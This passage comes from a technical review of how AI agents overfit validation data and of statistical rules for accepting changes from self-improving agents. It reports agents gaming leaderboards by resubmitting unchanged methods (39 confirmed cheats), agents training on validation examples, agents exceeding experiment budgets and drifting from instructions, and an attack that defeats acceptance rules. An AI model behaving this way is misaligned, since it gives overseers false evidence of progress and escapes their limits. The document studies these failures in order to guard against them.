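For the published benchmark, Aggarwal and colleagues used their own method with a small safeguard. They chose the smallest number of tasks that ranked the models almost as the full benchmark did and still did so with one task more or one task fewer. This makes it less likely that they picked a number that did well by luck. However, they had also found their method through repeated rounds of leaving one model out.

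### Strategies that fit into 32 tokens

Bertran and colleagues found much less overfitting with far more validation data. They followed Arora and Zhang's idea that a short description leaves little room for overfitting, and tested whether an agent's best strategy still worked after they reduced it to a few words. Their eight datasets included images, text and tables. Seven of the validation sets had 5,000 to 50,000 examples, and the eighth had five million tokens (words or parts of words) of text.

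1. An agent, the explorer, tried up to several hundred models on a dataset and saw the validation score of each.
2. For each new best model, a second agent read the record of the search and described the strategy in at most 32 tokens.
3. A third agent, the reproducer, received only this description, the training data and some starter code. It had no access to the validation set or the explorer's code.
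4. The researchers compared the validation scores of the reproducer's model and the explorer's.

The reproducer matched or beat the explorer at 38 of 41 checkpoints, each a new best model. The three failures were on image datasets, where the description left out necessary details. Without a description, the reproducer did only as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the 32-token descriptions did carry information. In one search, the explorer made about 30 non-default choices for a small language model. A 16-token description was enough to reproduce the model's performance, but with eight tokens performance dropped sharply.

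A score counted as matching if it was no more than 5% worse in relative terms, which at 90% accuracy allows a shortfall of 4.5 points. This comparison could therefore miss overfitting of a point or two. The explorer's scores on a separate holdout set, which it never saw, are better evidence. They closely followed its validation scores on all eight datasets.

The formal guarantee is weaker than these results. With descriptions of up to *B* tokens from a vocabulary of *V*, *n* validation examples and failure probability δ, the reproducer's validation score is within

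√( ((*B* + 1) ln *V* + ln(2/δ)) / (2*n*) )

of its true performance. For 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and 95% confidence, this is about 20 points with 5,000 examples and 6 points with 50,000. The guarantee doesn't cover the explorer's model at all. It also assumes that the agents had not already learned about the validation examples during their own training, which Bertran and colleagues could not completely rule out.

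They then tried to make the agents overfit by telling them to maximise validation accuracy "at all costs" and giving them the validation examples. For several tasks, they also used smaller validation sets or added wrong labels. The agents often trained on the validation examples, and at 38 of 102 checkpoints the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score. With descriptions of up to 128 tokens, the reproducer failed to match the explorer at every one of these 38 checkpoints, but at only 6 of the other 64.

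This shows that the method can detect gross overfitting. It is weaker evidence that the method can detect optimisation leakage, because training on validation examples is ordinary data leakage.

### Why some searches overfit and others did not

The search with 34 methods overfit badly, while some searches with several hundred models showed no clear sign of overfitting, so the number of trials does not explain the difference. The table compares the searches by the data used for scoring and by what the agents could control.

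| Search | Data behind each score | What the agent had access to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggarwal and colleagues | Six models | One error figure per method | Large validation gain, no gain on a seventh model |
| Hambardzumyan and colleagues, agents scoring themselves | Splits chosen by the agent | Validation examples and scoring code | No improvement after 24 hours |
| Hambardzumyan and colleagues, hidden evaluation | A fixed 10% of the labelled data | Scores only | Improvement up to 72 hours |
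| Bertran and colleagues, ordinary searches | 5,000 to 50,000 examples, or five million tokens | Scores only | Validation and holdout scores rose together |
| Bertran and colleagues, forced overfitting | Smaller or mislabelled sets in several tasks | Validation examples | Large gaps at 38 of 102 checkpoints |

Hiding the validation examples helps, but the first row shows that it is not enough when there are very few. An agent that sees only scores can still keep changes that happen to suit six models. With thousands of examples, a single score is precise enough to show most large improvements, and a change as general as a new optimiser can't easily fit the quirks of particular examples.

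The risk of overfitting also depends on the size of the real improvements. Bertran and colleagues found that agents did just as well when they were told only whether each model had beaten the best so far, which suggests that they were mostly choosing between strategies with large differences in performance. An agent that has already found the large improvements and is comparing gains of a tenth of a point is at greater risk, even with the same validation set.

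These comparisons come from different tasks and agents, so they don't show how much each condition matters. No study in the table varied the size of the validation set while keeping everything else the same.

### A full example: automated alignment research

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used agents to look for training methods that make language models behave better. They studied ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). For each kind, five agents worked in parallel on a small target model, proposing methods, training the model for about 30 minutes per method, and posting the scores on a shared leaderboard.

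The score came from three to five benchmarks for the behaviour in question, with an average of about 200 examples each. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved,

(score − original score) / (perfect score − original score),

and then took the geometric mean, which multiplies *k* shares together and takes the *k*th root. Shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1 give 0.25, while an ordinary average would give 0.30. A method that fails to improve any one of the benchmarks scores zero, so the agents could not win by exploiting a single benchmark. In a separate test, agents that optimised only one benchmark did not find methods that worked more generally.

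Under the search's stopping rule, each agent ran for 48 hours or until its performance levelled off. The agents produced roughly 150 scored methods for each behaviour, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the best score is "biased upwards" as a result. If 150 equally good methods had independent errors, the highest score would be about 2.6 standard errors too high. For an ordinary average of four benchmarks with 200 examples each and scores near 50%, that is about 4.7 percentage points, or less if the methods make similar errors.

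This affects the comparison with human researchers, who submitted 30 ideas for seven of the behaviours, or about four for each. The best agent method beat the best human idea every time, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But picking the best of four equally good ideas would inflate its score by only about one standard error, and the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the comparison as direct.

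Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score. Chen and colleagues checked 1,601 methods and confirmed cheating in 39, including 26 resubmissions of this kind. One agent described the practice as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked.

The researchers hid one benchmark per behaviour from the agents to test whether the improvements were real. The method at the top of the leaderboard beat the original model on all ten hidden benchmarks. This was a fair test because those benchmarks had no part in choosing the method.

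The researchers then took the leading methods from each leaderboard and further tested the one that scored best on the hidden benchmark. As they point out, choosing a method this way turned the hidden benchmark into a validation set, so the chosen method's score on it is likely to be too high.

The final test was Petri, an automated audit in which one language model invents scenarios and talks to the target model, and a judge rates the target's worst behaviour. Nothing in the main experiments was chosen by its Petri score. The chosen methods improved behaviour in almost every comparison, both on the original target models and on models up to 4.7 times as large. This is evidence that the methods work, although the leaderboard scores exaggerate how well.

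| Data | Used to | Can it fairly assess the final method? |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five benchmarks | Guide the search and rank the methods | No |
| One hidden benchmark | Choose among the leading methods | No, although it can fairly assess the top method on the leaderboard |
| Petri audit | Test the chosen method | Yes |

The researchers also wanted to reject methods that damaged the models' general abilities, but their test could miss moderate losses. They disqualified a method only if the 95% confidence interval for its score fell entirely below the original model's. With 200 or 300 examples per benchmark, a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points could pass. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten of the reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. None of these drops was large enough to disqualify a method, but if the methods had no effect on this ability, all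 ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times.

In a later experiment, an agent used Petri itself to guide the search. Over about 60 hours, it tested more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The model trained on the best set scored 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. Because the agent had searched for high Petri scores, Petri was now validation data, and the 65% should be checked with a fresh test.

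## 2025 and 2026: statistical rules for accepting an agent's changes

The loop that Karpathy's agent ran did not test whether the changes it accepted were real improvements or just lucky. In 2025 and 2026, several researchers proposed acceptance rules that make an agent less likely to keep a useless change. Some rules need new data for every test. Others let the agent keep using the same validation set but restrict what it learns from each result.

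### Counting the possible histories

If an agent learns only whether each change was accepted or rejected, the validation data can influence its next proposal only through the list of past decisions, as in the earlier example of 20 adaptive trials. After ten decisions, there are at most 1,024 possible lists. Dividing the permitted error among the proposals they lead to gives a bound that holds for whichever proposal the agent makes.

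Bertran and colleagues used this reasoning to derive a guarantee for a one-bit version of the Ladder, the 2015 leaderboard method. The agent may submit up to *T* models and learns only whether each one beat the best so far. The first model always counts as an improvement, because there is nothing to beat. The model that brings the *j*th improvement then depends on when the later improvements occurred, and the number of possibilities is at most

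*N*ⱼ = C(*T* − 1, *j* − 1),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With *n* examples and a permitted failure probability of δⱼ, the earlier bound for questions fixed in advance, applied to *N*ⱼ questions, gives a margin of error of

εⱼ = √( ln(2*N*ⱼ/δⱼ) / (2*n*) ).

The table uses 5,000 validation examples, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, with a total failure probability of 5% divided equally among the seven.

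| Improvement | Possible histories | Margin of error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2.4 |
| 2nd | 49 | 3.1 |
| 4th | 18,424 | 3.9 |
| 7th | 13,983,816 | 4.7 |

Without a limit on improvements, the bound would have to cover all 2⁴⁹ possible histories, and the margin would be 6.1 points.

The limit also ends the search. After the seventh improvement, the program accepts no more submissions, even if the agent has used only 30 of its 50. This stopping rule depends on how much the validation set has revealed. The developer has to fix both limits beforehand, because a margin calculated afterwards from the observed counts, such as five improvements in 30 submissions, is too small.

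On all eight datasets, agents given one-bit feedback matched or slightly beat agents given full scores, over three runs per dataset with each kind of feedback. On the five classification datasets, Bertran and colleagues also used a tighter formula that accounts for the smaller variation in scores near 100%. For a model with 94% accuracy on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, this formula narrows the margin from 4.7 points either way to 2.5 points below the score and 2.0 above. Across the five datasets, the margins ranged from 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the actual gaps between validation and holdout scores ranged from 0.0 to 1.9 points.

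These margins apply to each accepted model's score. They do not show that each acceptance was correct, because the one-bit Ladder accepts any higher score, even if the new model gets only one more example right.

### A test for every change

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposed a stricter rule called REUSE. In each round, an agent proposes up to *K* changes to the current system. REUSE compares each changed system with the current one on a fixed set of tasks, and the agent learns only which change was accepted, if any. With at least 95% probability, every change accepted in the whole search is a true improvement.

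The comparison is a paired sign test, which ignores tasks that both systems pass or both fail. Suppose the two systems differ on 200 of 2,000 tasks, and the new one passes 130 of those 200. If the new system were no better than the old one, it would have at most a 50% chance of being the one that passes each of these tasks. Its chance of passing 130 or more would then be at most about 1 in 75,000, so this result would be overwhelming evidence of improvement in a single planned test.

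It is not enough for REUSE late in a search, because the rule has to cover every comparison that might have taken place. If the agent has had *p* changes accepted before round *t*, those acceptances could have fallen in C(*t* − 1, *p*) different sets of rounds, and each could have been any of *K* changes. That makes C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*^*p* possible histories, each with *K* new changes to test. With a total error of α, each comparison gets

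δ = α / [ *t*(*t* + 1) × (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) × C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*^(*p*+1) ].

The sum of δ over all possible comparisons never exceeds α, however long the search runs, because the last two factors each sum to one. The factor 1/[*t*(*t* + 1)] does so over all rounds, and 1/[(*p* + 1)(*p* + 2)] over all numbers of acceptances.

In round 10, after two acceptances and with eight changes per round, there are 36 × 64 = 2,304 possible histories and 18,432 possible comparisons. With a total error probability of 5%, each comparison is allowed an error probability of about 2 in a billion. REUSE assigns half of that to the sign test and half to a lower limit for the size of the gain. In the example above, the new system would have to pass at least 143 of the 200 tasks on which the two systems differ.

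If two systems differ on a share *d* of tasks, the smallest true gain that REUSE can reliably detect is roughly

√( 2*d* ln(2/δ) / *n* ).

The next table applies both formulas with eight changes per round and systems that differ on 10% of tasks.

| Round | Earlier acceptances | Error allowed per comparison | Smallest gain, 2,000 tasks | Smallest gain, 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.6 in 1,000 | 2.7 points | 1.2 points |
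| 10 | 0 | 2.8 in 100,000 | 3.3 points | 1.5 points |
| 10 | 2 | 2.1 in a billion | 4.5 points | 2.0 points |
| 200 | 2 | 1.0 in 10¹⁴ | 5.7 points | 2.6 points |
| 200 | 6 | 1.3 in 10²⁵ | 7.6 points | 3.4 points |

Each rejection makes later acceptances only slightly harder, because it adds few possible histories, while each acceptance makes the next one noticeably harder. REUSE never ends the search itself, but a developer can calculate when the smallest detectable gain exceeds any gain they still expect.

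Some of this growing strictness is unavoidable. Sun and colleagues describe a searcher that attaches an irrelevant quirk to each small but real improvement. It sizes the improvement so that the rule accepts the change only if the quirk suits the evaluation tasks. After enough acceptances, the searcher submits a system that adds all the accepted quirks again and improves nothing else. This attack is related to the majority-vote attack and needs only "accepted" or "rejected" as feedback. Sun and colleagues prove that it defeats any rule in a broad class whose threshold rises much more slowly with each acceptance than the one in REUSE. The proof uses scores on a continuous scale, so it does not directly cover pass/fail tests.

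### Fewer false acceptances, similar final models

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a dataset for predicting the type of forest on a plot of land. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, proposed up to eight changes to a conventional machine-learning program. The researchers ran each acceptance rule 30 times with 2,000 evaluation examples and 30 times with 10,000. They checked every accepted change on 50,000 other examples and counted an acceptance as false if the change brought no gain on them.

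The simplest rule accepted the change with the largest gain on the evaluation set. Two others used a paired test, one allowing a 5% error rate for each comparison and the other dividing the 5% equally among all 1,600 possible comparisons.

| Rule | False acceptances, 2,000 examples | Final gain, in points | False acceptances, 10,000 examples | Final gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of eight | 75 of 390 | 7.04 | 71 of 426 | 7.19 |
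| 5% per comparison | 4 of 193 | 6.45 | 3 of 243 | 7.23 |
| 5% divided by 1,600 | 0 of 38 | 2.35 | 0 of 194 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0 of 97 | 7.02 | 0 of 177 | 7.19 |

With 2,000 examples, nearly one in five of the best-of-eight acceptances was false, yet the final models were as good as those from REUSE. Even the worst false acceptance lost only 0.89 points, and the real improvements outweighed these losses. On this evidence, a developer who wants only a good final model has little reason to adopt REUSE.

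The equal averages may make REUSE look better than it is. Only its agents could build up a draft on 20,000 development examples before submitting it, so they consulted the evaluation set only about four times per run. If each submission is a single draft, a fourth submission after two acceptances gets an error allowance of about 7 in 100,000, far more than the 2 in a billion calculated above. When the researchers removed the drafts and tested one change in every round, REUSE accepted an average of only one change per run with 2,000 examples. Four of the 30 runs with drafts reached gains of 9.7 to 10.8 points, and no run under any other rule did. The remaining 26 averaged about 6.5 points. The drafts may have led these searches to different models, so the table does not isolate the effect of the test.

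Sun and colleagues isolated the effect of the final test in a separate experiment. They weakened the development check so that poor candidates would pass it, then ran ten searches with the final test and ten without. REUSE rejected all nine candidates that brought no gain when it used the test, while the searches without it falsely accepted six candidates. Final performance again did not differ significantly.

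The case for REUSE is stronger when each acceptance has to be reliable, as when someone uses the record of the search to learn which changes worked or to apply one of them elsewhere. A best-of-eight log with 13 improvements typically contains two or three that are not real, and there is no way to tell which from the log. REUSE also provides a lower limit on total progress. With 2,000 examples, the limit from a direct comparison of the final and starting models averaged 3.1 points, less than half of the true gain, and it did not exceed the true gain in any of the 60 runs.

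### Betting on each comparison

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposed a test that can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It runs the old and new versions of an agent on the same examples, one example at a time, and ignores those that both versions get right or both get wrong. The test starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Each example that only the new version gets right multiplies the stake by 1.5, and each that only the old version gets right halves it. PACE accepts the change if the stake reaches 20.

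If the new version is no better, each bet is at best fair, so the average stake never rises above 1. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, no matter when the developer checks. Eight wins in a row are enough to reach 20, as are ten wins and one loss.

ZayxShawn tested PACE on small language models that revised their own instructions, using only 40 examples to decide on changes and 120 others to check the decisions. When no real gain was available, an agent that accepted every higher score made 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% were false, while PACE accepted almost none. The weakest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy by accepting every higher score. In another test, the researcher planted one harmful instruction for the agent to remove. PACE accepted the removal and no other change, with about 18% fewer evaluations. An ordinary paired test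 with a fixed number of examples did equally well on that task. All the results come from only five runs per setting.

PACE can easily miss a modest gain on so few examples. If a new version wins on 10% of examples and loses on 5%, its expected record on 40 examples is four wins and two losses, which leaves a stake of about 1.3.

The guarantee also covers only one change at a time, so an agent that tests 200 useless changes could accept ten of them on average. If the agent chooses its next change after seeing results on the same 40 examples, the bets may no longer be fair. ZayxShawn acknowledges this and treats the effect of reusing the examples as a question for experiments. The 5% rule in the Covertype comparison was a simplified version of PACE, and it falsely accepted a few changes at both sizes. PACE is a rule for when to stop testing one change, so a developer still needs another rule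 for when to end the search.

### New data for every test

In 2003 Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was useful. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test and sets one error budget for the whole search. The *k*th test gets a share of 1/[*k*(*k* + 1)], so with a total of 5% the first test gets 2.5% and the tenth gets 0.045%. Failed tests also use up their shares. As in clinical trials, the total stays within the budget however many tests are run.

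The tenth test gets over 200,000 times as much allowed error probability as a REUSE comparison in the earlier example, because it does not have to cover other possible histories. The agent chooses a change before the program tests it on examples that had no influence on the choice. The agent may see every earlier result in full, but each test needs new data. If two models differ on 10% of examples, the tenth test needs about 4,300 new examples to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point gain, and the first ten tests together need about 35,000, based on a normal approximation.

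To save data, a developer could draw each test sample at random from one fixed pool. Wu and colleagues show that this validly tests which model is better on that pool, even if examples repeat, but not which is better on new data. In their demonstration with a pool of images, the procedure accepted the first change and rejected the second, but two tests are too few to measure an error rate.

Error budgets can be less strict if some false claims are tolerable. *TACET* (Abuah, 2026) builds one such method, *alpha-investing*, into a programming language. Each successful claim restores part of the budget, so the order of claims matters. In one of the paper's examples, two claims both succeed in one order, but only one succeeds in the other.

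*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) also requires a new audit sample after the agent has settled on a change. If the agent uses the audit result to revise the change, the revised version needs another sample. The paper adds separate data for checking the scorer, since an automated judge might score a new version more on style than on substance. The permitted error is a total across all the changes and measures.

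Lonkar also requires evidence that a change does not reduce important abilities by more than a set amount. This reverses the burden of proof used by Chen and colleagues, whose alignment experiments disqualified a method only if the data showed that it had done damage. Lonkar measures losses against a fixed reference version, because an agent allowed to lose one point at each step relative to its previous version could lose ten points in ten steps. Lonkar tested the statistics in a simulation but did not try the system on a real agent.

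When data arrive in batches, each batch can be used first for testing and then for search. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) study agents that analyse randomised experiments. Their agent fixes its analysis before seeing a batch's outcomes, records the result permanently, and only then uses those outcomes to improve the analysis of later batches. In experiments with no true effect, tested across eleven language models, agents that searched and reported on the same data found a false effect 11.1% of the time, against a nominal 5%. The rule reduced this to 6.8%, close to the 7.5% for the models' first analyses, which involved no search.

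### One holdout set after the search

A developer can avoid testing every change by letting the agent search freely and using untouched data only to score the final result. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026), a working paper of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, adapts Karpathy's autoresearch in this way. The agent may edit only one file. A program that the agent may not change scores each version, and a log records every attempt. The researcher scores the final result on the holdout set once, after the search ends.

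Shin asked agents to find a better way of combining professional forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. Three searches used data up to 2016. Shin assembled the holdout data for 2017 to 2025 only after the searches had finished. The table shows forecast errors relative to those of a simple average of the forecasts, so lower is better.

| Search | Experiments | Error on search data | Error on holdout | Error on holdout without 2020 |
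|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| 2 | 228 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| 3 | 201 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |

All three searches seemed to beat the simple average by a wide margin, but the third did worse than the average on the holdout. An earlier method from the third search had a relative error of 0.870 on the search data and 1.005 on the holdout, so the later changes improved the search score but worsened the holdout forecasts. This looks like overtuning, but the holdout has only 36 quarters, and none of the three methods differs from the simple average by a statistically significant amount.

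Each search had a budget of about 200 experiments, which a script enforced by refusing to start a new session once the log was full. A session already under way could continue, so every search ran over. All three agents also drifted from their instructions, eventually going beyond the original method. Shin had told them not to combine it with others, but had also encouraged "more radical approaches" in the same file for when progress stalled. The holdout showed which final methods to doubt, but it could not correct any of these problems during the search.

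### What breaks the guarantees

The rules differ in what they restrict and what they promise.

| Rule | Feedback during the search | Data needed | What it guarantees if its assumptions hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-bit Ladder | Whether each model beat the best so far | One reusable set | A margin of error for each accepted model's score |
| REUSE | Which change the rule accepted, if any | One reusable set | At least a 95% chance that every accepted change is an improvement |
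| PACE | No formal restriction | Examples that did not influence the change | At most a 5% chance of accepting any one useless change |
| Statistical Gödel Machines | No restriction on earlier results | New examples for every test | At least a 95% chance that every accepted change is an improvement |
| Holdout after the search | Nothing from the holdout | One set, used once | A fair estimate for the final model |

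All of these rules assume that the agent has no other information about the evaluation data. But a language model may have been trained on a public benchmark or its answers, and limiting feedback during the search cannot undo that. Bertran and colleagues barred their agents from using pretrained image models on ImageNet for this reason. Shin's agents never had the holdout file, but the language model behind them may have learned about the economy after 2016 from its training text.

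Leaked scores invalidate the one-bit Ladder and REUSE. In REUSE, if an agent sees exact scores on 2,000 tasks for eight changes in each of nine rounds, about 10²³⁷ histories are possible, instead of the 2,304 in the worked example. A developer who watches the scores on a dashboard and rewrites the agent's instructions in response passes the same information to the agent. Restarting a disappointing search with a full error budget has a similar effect, so Wu and colleagues require the count of tests to carry over. They also put the scoring program, the data and the budget records where the agent can't change them.

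Even a sound test applies only to the kind of data it used. If users' tasks change, a change to the agent that really helped on the old tasks may hurt on the new ones. Shin's holdout includes the pandemic, and leaving out the four quarters of 2020 reduces the simple average's typical error from 2.98 points to 1.12. The tests also usually assume that examples are independent. A thousand tasks from ten software projects may provide much less evidence than a thousand unrelated ones, and a test that treats them as independent will accept too many changes.
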